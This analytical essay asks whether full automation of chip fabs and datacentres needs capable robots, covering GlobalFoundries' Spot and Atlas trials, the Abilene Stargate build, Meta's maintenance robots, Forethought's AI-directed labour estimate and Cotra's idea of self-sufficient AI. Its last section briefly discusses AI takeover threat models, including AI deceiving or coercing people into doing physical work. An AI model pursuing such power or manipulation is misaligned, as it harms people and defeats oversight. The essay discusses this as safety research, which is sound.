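Coleman thinks humanoid robots are extremely unlikely to arrive within ten years through ordinary human research, and he argues that they would make little difference if they did. Apart from maintenance and repair, he says, leading-edge fabs are already fully automated, and purpose-built machines are cleaner and more reliable than a humanoid would be. He compares a fab to a giant automatic waffle oven with one person beside it to fix the occasional fault, where replacing that person would hardly increase the number of waffles.

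Mistakes would also be expensive. A robot that confused two similar seals could disable an EUV machine. *Lithography systems*, from heise online, puts the price of a standard machine at €170 million to €200 million and a High-NA machine at about €350 million. Coleman expects fabs to demand months of testing before trusting a robot with such work. He thinks even perfectly reliable robots might increase production by less than one percent, by reducing scrap and improving yield.

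Coleman does not think the supply of technicians would be a lasting constraint either. He cites forecasts that 39 percent of technician jobs at chip factories could be vacant by 2030, and that the industry could be short of 90,000 skilled technicians. But training takes eight to ten weeks for an entry-level technician and about two years for a fully qualified one, and AGI could improve the courses. He thinks training people would be much faster than manufacturing millions of robots.

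This is persuasive for the next two or three years, but it doesn't settle his opening question, which is about the next decade. By his own figures, a fab takes 18 to 38 months to build and another one to two years to reach a good yield, so a fab that AGI began planning tomorrow would take at least two and a half years, and possibly more than five. Most of what AGI could do for fab construction would therefore come after his forecast ends. Forethought expects AI to direct human workers first and fully autonomous robot factories to come later, so a small effect from robots in the first few years would also fit its much more dramatic forecast.

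Robots might also matter more for building fabs than for running them. At first, companies could hire from a large pool of construction workers, electricians and technicians. If they wanted to build ten times as many fabs at once, and the equipment factories to supply them, they might run out of people to hire and train, but they could keep adding robots for as long as robot production kept growing. Coleman's point about quick training holds for an industry growing by 14 or 18 percent a year, but is weaker for one trying to grow tenfold.

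### Little extra speed does not mean no need for robots

Coleman asks how much robots would accelerate production if they were added to the existing workforce. His description of the fab suggests that production would stop if that workforce left. The person beside the waffle oven adds very little to the daily output, but without that person the oven stops at the first fault it can't clear itself.

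In a hypothetical fab with 1,000 machines, each needing hands-on work once every three months on average, about 11 machines a day would need attention. If nobody did this work, production would end long before all 1,000 had stopped, because every wafer has to pass through many types of machine and the fab has only a few of some types. Much more reliable machines would delay the shutdown but not prevent it.

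Even if Coleman is right that humanoid robots would barely speed up chip production, full automation may still need capable robots. A fab could do without them only if specialised machines such as Dextro could do all the remaining repairs, including repairing each other.

### Spot and Atlas at GlobalFoundries

GlobalFoundries has used mobile robots in its fabs for longer than most chipmakers, though it does not make the most advanced chips. Boston Dynamics (2026) announced in November that GlobalFoundries would use more four-legged Spot robots at sites in the United States, Germany and Singapore. GlobalFoundries has used Spot at its fab in Burlington, Vermont, for more than four years.

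Since April, two Spot robots at GlobalFoundries in Singapore have walked nearly 900 kilometres and completed more than 90,000 inspections, roughly 400 a day, with a mission success rate of 99 percent. They work in the sub-fab, the area below the cleanroom that holds pumps and other supporting equipment. GlobalFoundries also moved 875 routine inspections to the newest hardware and software in two weeks, and it plans to more than double that number.

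Spot can read gauges, measure temperatures and detect air leaks. The Singapore results are good evidence that a robot can find its way around a crowded working fab for months and collect useful readings, although Boston Dynamics does not define a successful mission. They are much weaker evidence that a robot could do repairs, because Spot's inspections do not require it to loosen a bolt, pull out a part or fit a seal. A robot can usually go back for a reading it missed, but it may break the machine if it fits a part badly.

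Inspection may not need a walking robot. Adrien Plouffe, an automation engineer at GlobalFoundries, told Semiconductor Engineering that in older plants with few built-in sensors, bringing one sensor to many machines costs far less than fitting sensors to each. But engineers could build sensors into a new fab from the start. When Spot finds a fault, a person still fixes it. Marco da Silva, who runs the Spot business at Boston Dynamics, said the robots let maintenance teams spend less time looking for problems and more time fixing them.

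The Atlas humanoid could provide more direct evidence, because it has hands. Boston Dynamics and GlobalFoundries will begin testing it on site in early 2027. GlobalFoundries will be the first company outside the car industry to do so, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries*. The two companies want to find possible uses for humanoids, work out what the fabs would have to change, and start training Atlas for specific tasks. They have not named the tasks, so Atlas may start with carrying and loading, as STMicroelectronics' humanoid did, while people still do the repairs.

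## Datacentres: building them and keeping them running

Finished chips are useless until crews install them in a building with enough power and cooling. A large datacentre takes thousands of people to build and far fewer to run. Driverless machines do some of the groundwork, but people do nearly all the wiring and pipework. Most robots that could repair servers are still being tested.

### Who builds a datacentre

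A large project divides into these trades:

| Trade | Work on site | Machines that work without an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Earthworks | Levelling ground, digging trenches, driving piles | Self-driving excavators and pile drivers |
| Steel, concrete and walls | Pouring floors, bolting frames, fitting panels | Few, though factories can make the parts in advance |
| Electrical | Laying cable, connecting switchgear and backup power | No established example |
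| Cooling | Joining pipes, installing pumps and chillers | No established example |
| Racks and cabling | Moving server cabinets into place, plugging in cables | Self-driving rack carriers, with cabling robots on trial |
| Commissioning | Testing power, cooling and servers together, fixing faults | Software can run many tests, but people fix the faults |

ENR's *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job* describes a campus in Abilene, Texas, where Crusoe, a company that builds datacentres and power plants, broke ground in summer 2024. The campus became the first working site of Stargate, OpenAI's datacentre programme. The original plan was for two buildings, but six months into the project Crusoe asked for eight. Each building has four data halls, and each hall can hold up to 500 racks (server cabinets) and 25 megawatts of computing equipment. A hall takes about ten months to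 build and connect to power.

Crusoe had just over 1,000 construction workers at its Abilene, Texas site in January 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). By late July there were 2,785, and the builders expected a peak of nearly 5,000. Later in the year, Crusoe thanked 7,000 people who came to the site every day, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*.

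The electrical contractor, Rosendin, had more than 1,200 of the workers in July, over two-fifths of the total. Southland Brandt, which installs the cooling, expected to need more than 900. Building costs also suggest that much of the work happens indoors. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI datacentres, lists $292 million for one of the buildings and another $384 million for fitting it out. Some of the second sum pays for equipment, so it doesn't measure labour, but a robot that could only put up the shell would leave much of the work undone.

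By May 2025, crews had worked about 2.75 million hours on the first two buildings, which were designed for 200 megawatts of computing equipment and were not quite finished. That is nearly 1,400 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. Crusoe expected the first phase to create just over 100 permanent jobs, including datacentre technicians, turbine operators and maintenance staff. A permanent staff of 100 would take about 14 years to work as many hours.

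Companies that want datacentres sooner therefore have much more to gain from automating construction than upkeep. Full automation requires automating both, as it does for fabs.

Work also continues after a building is officially complete. In its estimates for another Stargate site in Texas, the research organisation Epoch AI assumes that the computers start running six months after the listed completion dates, to allow for installation and commissioning.

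### Driverless machines

*New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) reports that the most successful construction robots have long been small machines that do one repetitive task, but that this is starting to change. In August 2026, the Japanese investment group SoftBank put $200 million into Gravis Robotics, a Swiss company selling software and equipment that let an ordinary excavator move around a site and dig without a driver (ServerNews, *SoftBank дала $200 млн на ускорение оснащения экскаваторов автономным ИИ-управлением*, 2026).

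Robots already drive piles commercially. *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026) reports that ten machines from Built Robotics drive nearly 1,000 steel piles a day, or about 100 each, at a Louisiana solar farm that will help power Hyperion, Meta's largest datacentre project. Each machine weighs 72 tons and repeats one operation across an open field, so it has little in common with a humanoid.

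The result is good evidence that specialised machines can take over heavy outdoor work. It is much weaker evidence about work inside a data hall, where electricians, pipefitters and other crews share a crowded space and an installer may have to work overhead or around something another crew has just put in.

In April 2026, the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times reported that SoftBank planned to create a datacentre construction company called Roze and list it on a US stock exchange by the end of the year at a value of about $100 billion. Roze would use robots to make construction more efficient, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank reportedly plans to spin off $100B data center construction venture* (2026). Capacity's *SoftBank plans $100bn US IPO for AI and robotics firm Roze* (2026) noted that the company had not yet shipped a product or published any revenue, and that SoftBank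 declined to comment.

SoftBank has robotics businesses to draw on. It struck a $5.4 billion deal in 2025 for the robotics division of the Swiss engineering company ABB, and it has invested in several other robot makers, according to ServerNews' *SoftBank готовится отправить роботов строить дата-центры*. But the reports did not say which construction jobs Roze's robots would do or how many people would work beside them. Roze is evidence only of what investors want, since there was no site where anyone could measure the robots' performance.

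### The shortage of workers and the other limits on building

Robots would speed up construction most if builders could not find enough people. In January 2025, the US trade group Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC) forecast that the whole US construction industry would need to attract 439,000 additional workers that year, according to Contractor Supply Magazine's *ABC* (2025). This figure, sometimes quoted as the shortage in late 2025, did not measure vacancies at datacentres.

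ABC now forecasts that the construction industry will need 349,000 additional workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027, according to Construction Executive's *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds* (2026). Metal Construction News' *Construction Industry Needs 349K Workers To Meet Demand* (2026) attributes most of the 2026 need to expected retirements rather than higher spending. The AI boom is therefore not the main cause of the 2026 figure, though it could make the shortage much worse. ABC assumes that each extra billion dollars of construction spending adds about 3,550 jobs, so another $100 billion a year would require roughly 355,000 more workers.

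These forecasts deserve some caution because ABC represents contractors, who benefit from a larger supply of workers, and its model is proprietary. ABC's chief economist, Anirban Basu, warned that a shortfall would raise labour costs, especially in certain occupations and regions, according to Fortune (2026). A single well-funded project can overcome a shortage by paying higher wages. Rosendin told ENR that it had not struggled to fill its crews at Abilene, where it brought in workers from as far away as California and Maine. But if every datacentre company tried to grow tenfold at once, they would compete for the same electricians.

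A builder with unlimited labour would still have to wait for a grid connection, transformers, turbines and permits. At Abilene, the local 200-megawatt substation could not supply the enlarged campus, so the project added a gas power plant of about 340 megawatts, which meant buying turbines and applying for a permit. Epoch AI's review of the Stargate sites also lists financing, equipment purchases and political opposition as obstacles. Lordstown, Ohio, for example, has banned future datacentres.

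Construction robots would not shorten any of these waits. Robots in transformer factories might shorten some of them, and full automation has to include such factories. Permits and local bans depend on people's decisions, so they would remain even if machines did all the work.

The limit can also shift from equipment to labour within one company's projects. According to ACP, a publisher of construction magazines, so much equipment arrived at Crusoe's sites in West Texas that it was waiting for electricians to install it. Faster deliveries alone would therefore not have finished those buildings sooner. This does not prove that electricians were scarce, because a builder may stock up so that crews never run out of parts.

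Better planning can save time too. When the Abilene team had to swap out some equipment, they faced a potential delay of 154 days. Eighty-four office staff from several contractors worked on the problem and cut the delay to 28 days. AI could help with this kind of replanning without robots, and people could then do the physical work by following its instructions.

### Robots that maintain servers

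In August 2026, WIRED reported, based on interviews with current and former employees, that Meta was testing robots for hands-on maintenance. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarises the findings. Since June 2025, Meta has been testing two robots from Watney Robotics, each with two arms, on network cabling at its campus in Altoona, Iowa. It is also evaluating a Kinova arm for switching servers off and on. According to Techstrong IT, Meta is testing ABB robots with four wheels and a six-axis arm at its Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio. They reseat components, pulling a part out and pushing it back in to restore the connection.

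People supervise all of these tests, and the robots are slower than technicians. tbreak notes that staff also have to open doors for the robots and guide them between buildings. The published accounts give no success rate or completion time for any task, so it is impossible to tell how close the robots are to useful work.

A Meta worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping robot could take over up to 80 percent of the workload in some roles. This is one employee's guess about a machine that does not yet work well enough. Even if the guess is right, technicians would still have to do at least 20 percent of the work, though each could look after up to five times as much equipment.

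Meta has acknowledged internally that robots are not equipped for the intensive cabling that Nvidia's GB300 AI systems require. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the field had produced "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution." Bai (2026) reports in *Meta prova i robot nei data center* that robots in earlier trials elsewhere in the industry sometimes crushed servers while attempting simple operations, but that robot hardware has since become cheaper and the AI models that control it much more capable.

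The robots already in regular service at Meta have easier jobs. Self-driving machines carry heavy racks, and others scan barcodes to track inventory. A finger-like device presses the power button on a Mac Mini on remote command. Even the inventory robots have trouble with corners and loose cables, and their greyscale cameras cannot distinguish a red warning light from a green one. Fortune (2026) reported in March that four-legged robots such as Spot also patrol datacentres. These patrols, like Spot's inspections at GlobalFoundries, do not involve repairs.

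Two Chinese companies demonstrated robots doing more delicate work at an industrial fair in Shanghai in September 2026. AgiBot's Genie G2 inserted, with millimetre precision, the small optical modules that connect servers to fibre-optic cables. Flexiv's robot used vision and force sensing to plug memory cards and cooling fans into running servers. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* reports that a factory in Shanghai already uses Flexiv's system to install memory cards.

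Flexiv's factory installation is the strongest of these cases, because the robot has a real production job. But a factory can present every server to the robot at the same height and angle, while a technician in a datacentre first has to find the faulty machine and reach it through cables. AgiBot's demonstration took place at a trade fair, where the company could choose the conditions. City News Service does not report either robot's failure rate or how often people have to step in.

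Hyperscale Data also plans to train robots at a datacentre. It intends to buy 143 humanoids from AgiBot for $13.4 million, or about $94,000 each, and to send the first 30 to a laboratory at its datacentre in Michigan, according to ServerNews. The robots will work beside people, collect data for training models and help to operate the site. There are no results yet to show whether they can do this work.

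### Designing the building for the machines

Datacentre companies choose the layout of their buildings and can reuse it many times. Instead of building a robot that can handle everything, they can remove the tasks that are awkward for robots or standardise them.

The Abilene project did this to help human crews. Its designers used only four types of outside wall panel, and a factory made all the panels for a building in under 40 days. Crews then fitted 15 to 20 a day and enclosed each building in less than eight weeks. Other factories assembled pipes, wiring and supports into large units before delivery. The halls are very repetitive, and the project lead, John Arcello, said a visitor who took 20 steps inside one had seen all of it.

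Prefabrication moves work from an unpredictable site to a factory, where fixed machines are much easier to use. But someone still has to lift each unit into position, join its pipes and cables to the next one, and find out why a joint leaks. Abilene's builders used prefabrication wherever they could and still needed thousands of people. However, its designers were trying to save time with human crews. A building designed from the start for robotic assembly might have connectors that lock together without wiring or pipefitting on site.

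Redesign has gone further in maintenance. SoftBank has presented a server rack without cables, so that robots can install and remove servers, replace faulty modules and carry out checks. With no cables in the way, a simple machine on rails could slide a server out, which would require much less of the skill that Meta's cabling robots lack. Power buttons are an even easier case, since most servers built for datacentres can be restarted remotely.

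Operators can also take the equipment to the robot. ABB says it and the start-up Molg have developed robotic cells that take apart datacentre equipment for reuse and recycling. A self-driving carrier could bring a broken server to a similar cell for repair, where good lighting, fixtures and the right tools would make the work more predictable than in a crowded aisle. Disassembly for recycling is easier than repair, though, because the equipment does not have to work afterwards.

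Some repairs may not be worth doing. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of the working servers in a hall fail each year and nobody replaces them. About 77 percent would still work after five years, when the owner might want to replace the whole generation anyway. Leaving failed servers in place would suit sites that people cannot easily reach. Bai reports that supporters of robotic datacentres told WIRED that removing people would make sites underwater or in space more practical.

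Operators can less easily leave faults unrepaired in cooling and power equipment, because one failed pump or switch can shut down many servers. Spare pumps would give the operator more time for repairs, and standard modules that a fixed machine could swap would reduce the need for a technician. As in a fab, the operator would also need machines to service the rail systems, carriers and repair cells.

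Upkeep in a new, purpose-built datacentre therefore probably does not need general-purpose robots, although nobody has yet run a large datacentre without technicians. Existing datacentres are harder to automate because their aisles, doors and cables suit people. A robot that can work in places not prepared for it would be more useful there than a specialised machine.

Construction is more likely to need capable robots, at least for the last part of the electrical and cooling work. Specialised machines can dig and drive piles, and factories can make ever larger modules, but the ground and grid connection differ at each site, and crews have to correct unexpected mistakes. If designers could reduce all of this to a few standard operations, specialised machines might be enough. Abilene relied heavily on standard parts, but its workforce still rose from about 1,000 to 7,000 within a year.

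## People directed by AI: acceleration without robots

Companies could have AI direct the human crews who wire data halls and repair etching machines, without waiting for robots that can do this work. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought expect this to be the first stage of very rapid growth in the physical economy, before robots staff the factories. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, which could just be a phone, and AI would watch them work and advise each of them in real time. It would also use the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and adjust the plans for large projects as it tracked everyone's progress.

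This stage needs better AI but not better robots, so it could start early. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, though they call their work a rough research note. If they are even partly right, the hardware pipeline could grow much faster before capable robots exist.

### Where the factor of ten comes from

The estimate multiplies three gains:

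| Source of the gain | Estimate | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2× | AI advice brings average workers close to the level of the best |
| Better-run organisations | 3× | AI planning brings average firms close to the level of the top firms |
| More manual workers | 2× | People leave office jobs that AI can do and take up manual work |

The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10.

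The first factor is based on the pay of US labourers, who earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and on studies of output in mostly manual jobs. In one study, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. A worker three standard deviations above the mean would therefore produce 1.6 times the average, or 1.9 times based on a similar study. If output follows a normal distribution, as this calculation assumes, only about one worker in 740 is at least three standard deviations above the mean. AI advice would have to bring the typical worker up to that level, although some of the best workers' advantage presumably comes from strength, coordination and years of practice.

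The factor could also be too low. In the comments on Forethought's post, David Manheim objected that the best workers may be many times better than average, which a normal distribution would not reflect. Replying to another comment, one of the post's two authors agreed that the gain might be larger outside the United States, but added that AI instruction alone might not bring workers to the top level.

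For the second factor, Davidson and Hadshar use three papers in which a firm two standard deviations above the average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, from a later series of forum posts, gives a reason to expect a much smaller gain. In US statistics, a factory at the 90th percentile of its industry makes about 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average factory. But only about a third of the spread between factories comes from management, research, information technology and workers' education, which AI could plausibly supply. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error. In proportional terms, a third of the gap is about 12 to 15 percent more output. Applying the same share to Davidson and Hadshar's range gives a factor of only 1.2 to 1.5.

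The third factor applies better to a rich country with many office workers than to the world as a whole. One commenter pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers globally, and expected many office workers to choose unemployment benefits or a basic income over a manual job.

### Whether the gains multiply

Multiplying the factors counts some gains twice. Workers' education is one of the reasons some factories outperform others, so part of the gain attributed to better-run organisations comes from better-educated workers.

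The multiplication also ignores the supply of machines. Twice as many workers will not usually make twice as much with the same equipment. A standard formula from economics, which Davidson and Hadshar do not use here, makes this visible:

Y = A × K^0.4 × (q × L)^0.6

Y is output, A is how well organisations are run, K is the stock of machines and buildings, q is the productivity of each worker, and L is the number of workers. The exponents are illustrative. Suppose K stays fixed while q and L both double. If A triples, as Forethought assumes, output rises about 6.9 times. If A rises only 15 percent, output rises about 2.6 times. The tenfold figure therefore looks optimistic while the stock of machines barely changes, but even a doubling would be a very large acceleration.

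Some plants could not manage even that. Metal and chemical plants typically run day and night already, as a commenter noted, and silicon refining is a chemical process. The commenter thought a tenfold rise was not feasible if factories kept making the same products, but might be if they switched to more valuable ones, such as robots. Davidson and Hadshar are also more cautious in Forethought's appendix. They consider whether a combined sixfold gain from better workers and better firms could make the stock of robots double six times as fast, but they call this aggressive because it is hard to build new factories quickly.

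Chip fabrication probably has less to gain from AI direction than most industries, because fabs are already so automated. AI direction could help more where people still do most of the physical work, such as assembling lithography machines, fitting out fabs and wiring datacentres.

### Trials of guided work

There is little good evidence on manual workers, and the studies are small. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026) tested a system on eight people. The system uses one camera to follow a worker's hands, check each stage of an assembly task and display guidance. Full guidance produced the highest composite score, 0.27 points above partial guidance and 0.42 above none. People without guidance improved about as fast as those with full guidance but started lower, so practice alone did not close the gap in the test's 12 cycles. The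 score partly reflects how well people moved and does not measure how much more they could make in a shift with guidance.

Other systems for factory workers do narrower jobs. *Optimizing Multitask Industrial Processes with Predictive Action Guidance* (2025) describes a workstation that detects a wrong or badly oriented part and tells the worker how to correct it. It also describes a system that warns when a tool is at the wrong angle. Many such systems follow fixed rules, so they are less effective on complex assembly lines. An AI that understood the whole job might do much better, but these systems provide no evidence either way.

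Some researchers have tested remote guidance with human experts in the role AI would take. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) summarises a simulation in which doctors advised emergency crews while watching live video from the crews' glasses. The fifteen teams analysed had fewer communication breakdowns than teams using radio, but their calls took longer than phone calls. The doctors also missed some of what they needed to see. An AI adviser would have the same trouble if the camera pointed the wrong way, however good its judgement.

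The larger trials involve desk work. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, lists consultants, web developers and customer service agents among the groups studied in randomised trials. In the best-known study of customer service, AI assistance raised productivity by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent for novices, according to *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026). The AI helped by passing on what experienced staff knew but had never written down. For the same study, *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reports an average gain of 15 percent in issues resolved per hour.

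Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. Everyone did better with AI, and people with less education gained substantially more.

These results support the idea behind Forethought's first factor, that AI can bring weaker workers closer to the best, but they give less support for the factor's size. Even the novices' 34 percent gain is only about a third of the way to a doubling. Customer service agents can also use a suggested sentence immediately, while a pipefitter who gets advice still has to make the joint.

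### How far faster thinking can speed up a project

If AI speeds up only the mental part of a project, the manual part limits the total gain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Let f be the share of the project's time that AI speeds up, and k the number of times faster that part becomes. The whole project then runs S times faster, where

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k).

Suppose 60 percent of a project's time is mental work and AI does that work ten times faster. The manual work still takes 40 percent of the original time and the mental work now takes 6 percent, so the project takes 46 percent as long and runs about 2.2 times faster. Even if the mental work took no time, the project would run only 2.5 times faster.

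For heavy industry, 60 percent may be close to right. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* breaks down the jobs that an automated economy would need in order to keep building machines, such as construction and machining. More than half of the tasks would be unnecessary or suit a remote worker. Another 8 percent involve looking at or measuring something, 6 percent involve operating vehicles and other machines, and 33 percent involve movement and manual dexterity. These are shares of tasks across many jobs, so they are only a rough guide to how long each part of a single project takes. In the earlier chip-process example, mental work took only a quarter of the time, so the same tenfold speed-up would make the whole process about 1.3 times as fast.

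The formula leaves out several things that could raise the gain. AI advice might speed up the manual work too. If guided crews in the illustrative project worked 1.5 times faster, the project would run about 3.1 times faster, above the formula's limit of 2.5. AI could also redesign the process to reduce manual work on site, as the Abilene builders did by ordering wall panels from a factory.

The formula also doesn't measure how many projects can run at once. If AI took over planning, planners could join construction crews, and a company could put up more buildings in a year even if each one took as long as before. Binder (2026) makes a similar point about a whole economy in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow up to 20-fold without more workers.

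The formula omits other factors that lower the gain. It assumes mental and manual work happen one after the other. If engineers already plan the next stage while crews build the current one, faster planning saves less time. Waiting for an electrical transformer to arrive or for concrete to harden also counts as time AI has not shortened, and extra workers would not shorten it either.

### Consent, training, regulation and pay

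People would have to agree to work this way. An AI that gives constant advice has to watch workers constantly, and *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a review of smart glasses, warns that such systems could become unnecessary surveillance. Davidson and Hadshar accept that workers might lose some freedom in exchange for higher productivity. They say this way of working will be possible, but don't claim it would be good.

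Giving workers more control might make the system more acceptable while preserving its benefit. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) points out that a wrong instruction or a late warning can endanger workers and disrupt production, so workers need to be able to inspect and override the advice. *From Automation to Augmentation* argues that the gain from AI depends on whether people can understand its reasoning and act on their own judgement. Both papers give workers a much more active role than simply following spoken instructions.

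Training is harder for the most skilled jobs. One commenter on Forethought's post argued that nobody can be micromanaged into being good at a physical task, because muscle memory takes practice, and that AI would do better to adapt existing machinery. This is a serious objection to the idea that office workers could quickly become electricians, but it matters less for people who already have the skill and need only a better plan or a faster diagnosis. Newcomers could also take on simpler jobs fairly soon, since, according to Coleman, fabs can train entry-level technicians within weeks.

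AI would also have to learn from the workers. Another commenter gave the example of a machine with a screw that someone has to tighten before each use, a step no manual mentions. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* replies that remote office jobs also depend on unwritten knowledge, so an AI able to do all of those jobs would have to be good at acquiring it. The AI would still need time to learn at each site.

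Regulation could delay all of this. Forethought names both regulation and people's ability to adapt as limits on how quickly AI direction could spread. Binder argues that if one US state restricted robots, construction would move to another. Companies could move AI-directed projects in the same way, but they couldn't move existing fabs or datacentres.

Pay could draw in more workers. Binder expects investors in an AI boom to outbid everyone else for construction workers and machinery, so that more people might work in factories for a time. Davidson and Hadshar are less sure that wages would rise, because office workers moving into manual jobs would increase the supply of labour. They do expect continuing demand for physical labour to encourage companies to develop robots. The stage of AI-directed labour might then be short, or overlap with the robots that follow it, although Davidson and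 Forethought's William MacAskill still put it first in a later podcast, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

### Output when the people leave

These obstacles don't make robots necessary for acceleration. Even if AI direction only doubled the output of construction crews and equipment makers, the pipeline could grow much faster with existing machines. The first claim is therefore weak when applied to acceleration, at least until companies run out of people to hire and train.

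AI direction alone cannot fully automate production, because every gain in this stage multiplies the work of people. In the formula for output, if L is zero then Y is zero, however well AI runs the organisation. AI direction could reduce the number of people a nearly self-sufficient AI would need, but reducing it to zero would require machines that do the manual work, including building more machines.

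## An AI population that needs no people

The strictest form of full automation involves no people. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, using the chips, factories, power plants and robots it already had. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, wrote in January that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects it to take about 50 years, if it happens at all. They disagree mainly about how soon robots could replace the last manual workers.

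### What self-sufficiency requires

To stay switched on, the AI systems would need robots to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power supply, the buildings and the chips. They could at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those efficiency gains ran out, they would have to expand the whole hardware pipeline. Cotra expects that long-term growth would also require them to invent substitutes for scarce materials and protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

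By Cotra's definition, an AI population is not self-sufficient if people still build and maintain the power plants, even if AI could do that work with robots that nobody has installed yet. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can and could take over slower parts of their supply chain. A delay that short is more plausible for chip designers than for quartz mines or power grids, where new equipment takes years to install.

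Cotra chose this standard because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would soon shut down. But they could take power earlier by tricking or coercing people into doing the physical work, so she argues against waiting for self-sufficiency before adopting safety measures.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds for any sector of the economy. They can be written using Y(people, AI) for the sector's output with both people and AI, Y(people, 0) for its output without AI, and Y(0, AI) for its output without people.

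| Threshold | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Y(0, AI) > 0 | Machines alone produce something, however little |
| Parity | Y(0, AI) > Y(people, 0) | Losing the AI hurts output more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Y(0, AI) > Y(people, AI) | Removing the people raises output |

A sector that makes 100 units with people and AI together, 10 without people and 30 without AI has reached adequacy but not parity. Farming has not reached adequacy, because it would produce nothing without people, although losing modern machinery would probably cut yields by well over 90 percent. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner adds nothing to a computer's play.

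Full automation of the hardware pipeline is roughly what Cotra calls adequacy in AI production. Self-sufficiency requires slightly more, because the pipeline must also make new machines at least as fast as the old ones wear out.

Cotra expects AI research to cross the thresholds before production does. She thinks it will reach adequacy within a couple of years, and would not be totally shocked if it already had. She allows another couple of years for parity and one more for supremacy. The resulting AI would need far less data than today's systems to learn skills such as mining or chip manufacturing. Production could then cross its own thresholds about as fast as companies could deploy the AI widely enough and build enough machines for it to control.

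This last step is the least certain. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes AI agents doing months of software work. The agents do best when they can easily test their work and keep correcting it. They are much worse at deciding how to use expensive resources, and the researcher thinks AI is at least several years from matching top experts at this. Feedback in fabs is mostly slow and expensive, so AI that is better than people at software research might still take a long time to learn chip production.

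The same researcher gives AI research just under a 30 percent chance of being fully automated by the end of 2028, about twice the earlier estimate. An unofficial summary of the post, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, lists median dates of early 2031 for parity in AI research and late 2034 for parity across the AI supply chain and in conflict. It lists early 2030 as Cotra's date for research parity. These dates are second-hand, but they suggest that another forecaster also expects parity in production to come several years after parity in research.

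### Robot brains, bodies and repairs

Cotra and Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated the question in Asterisk in June 2026. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent, and the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 percent.

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks the main obstacle is the AI that controls them, as it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful almost at once. Lee thinks AI might be clever enough within ten years but would still lack adequate bodies. He points to the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with exactly the right force.

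Cotra suggested asking whether engineers could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem would be cost, which usually falls as production grows. Otherwise, engineers would still lack some basic knowledge. Lee also conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines around them, for example with bigger knobs. The difficulty of building good hands is therefore a weaker objection over 20 years than over five.

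Lee's argument about durability is stronger. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. He cites Starship's delivery robots, which are simple boxes on wheels. They seemed ready to spread everywhere when he visited six years ago, but they still haven't. He suspects maintenance, reliability and thin profit margins held them back. He expects that going from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots will take 10 to 20 years.

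A simple model shows why durability matters more when robots have to replace themselves. Let N be the number of robots, T the years of robot work needed to make one more robot, including its share of mining and factory building, and L the average working life of a robot in years. Then

growth per year = N × (1/T − 1/L).

The population grows only if a robot lasts longer (L) than it takes to make another (T). If T is one year and robots last ten, their number doubles in about nine months. If they last two years, doubling takes about 17 months, and if they last one year, the population doesn't grow. Repairs can extend L, since a worn elbow motor can be replaced without scrapping the robot, but robots doing repairs have less time to build new ones.

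### Tacit knowledge and the last workers

Lee's next objection concerns tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that workers have never written down. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because the thousands of missing specialists knew things such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing.

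Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating scarce specialists is profitable. More capable AI could also rediscover some of it by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. Lee's example is harsher than the future Cotra forecasts, since it removes every expert at once, while real automation would give AI years to learn beside them. But her first reply is more convincing for TSMC than for a small supplier several steps up the supply chain, where recording what the staff know is less profitable. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out the same difference in incentives.

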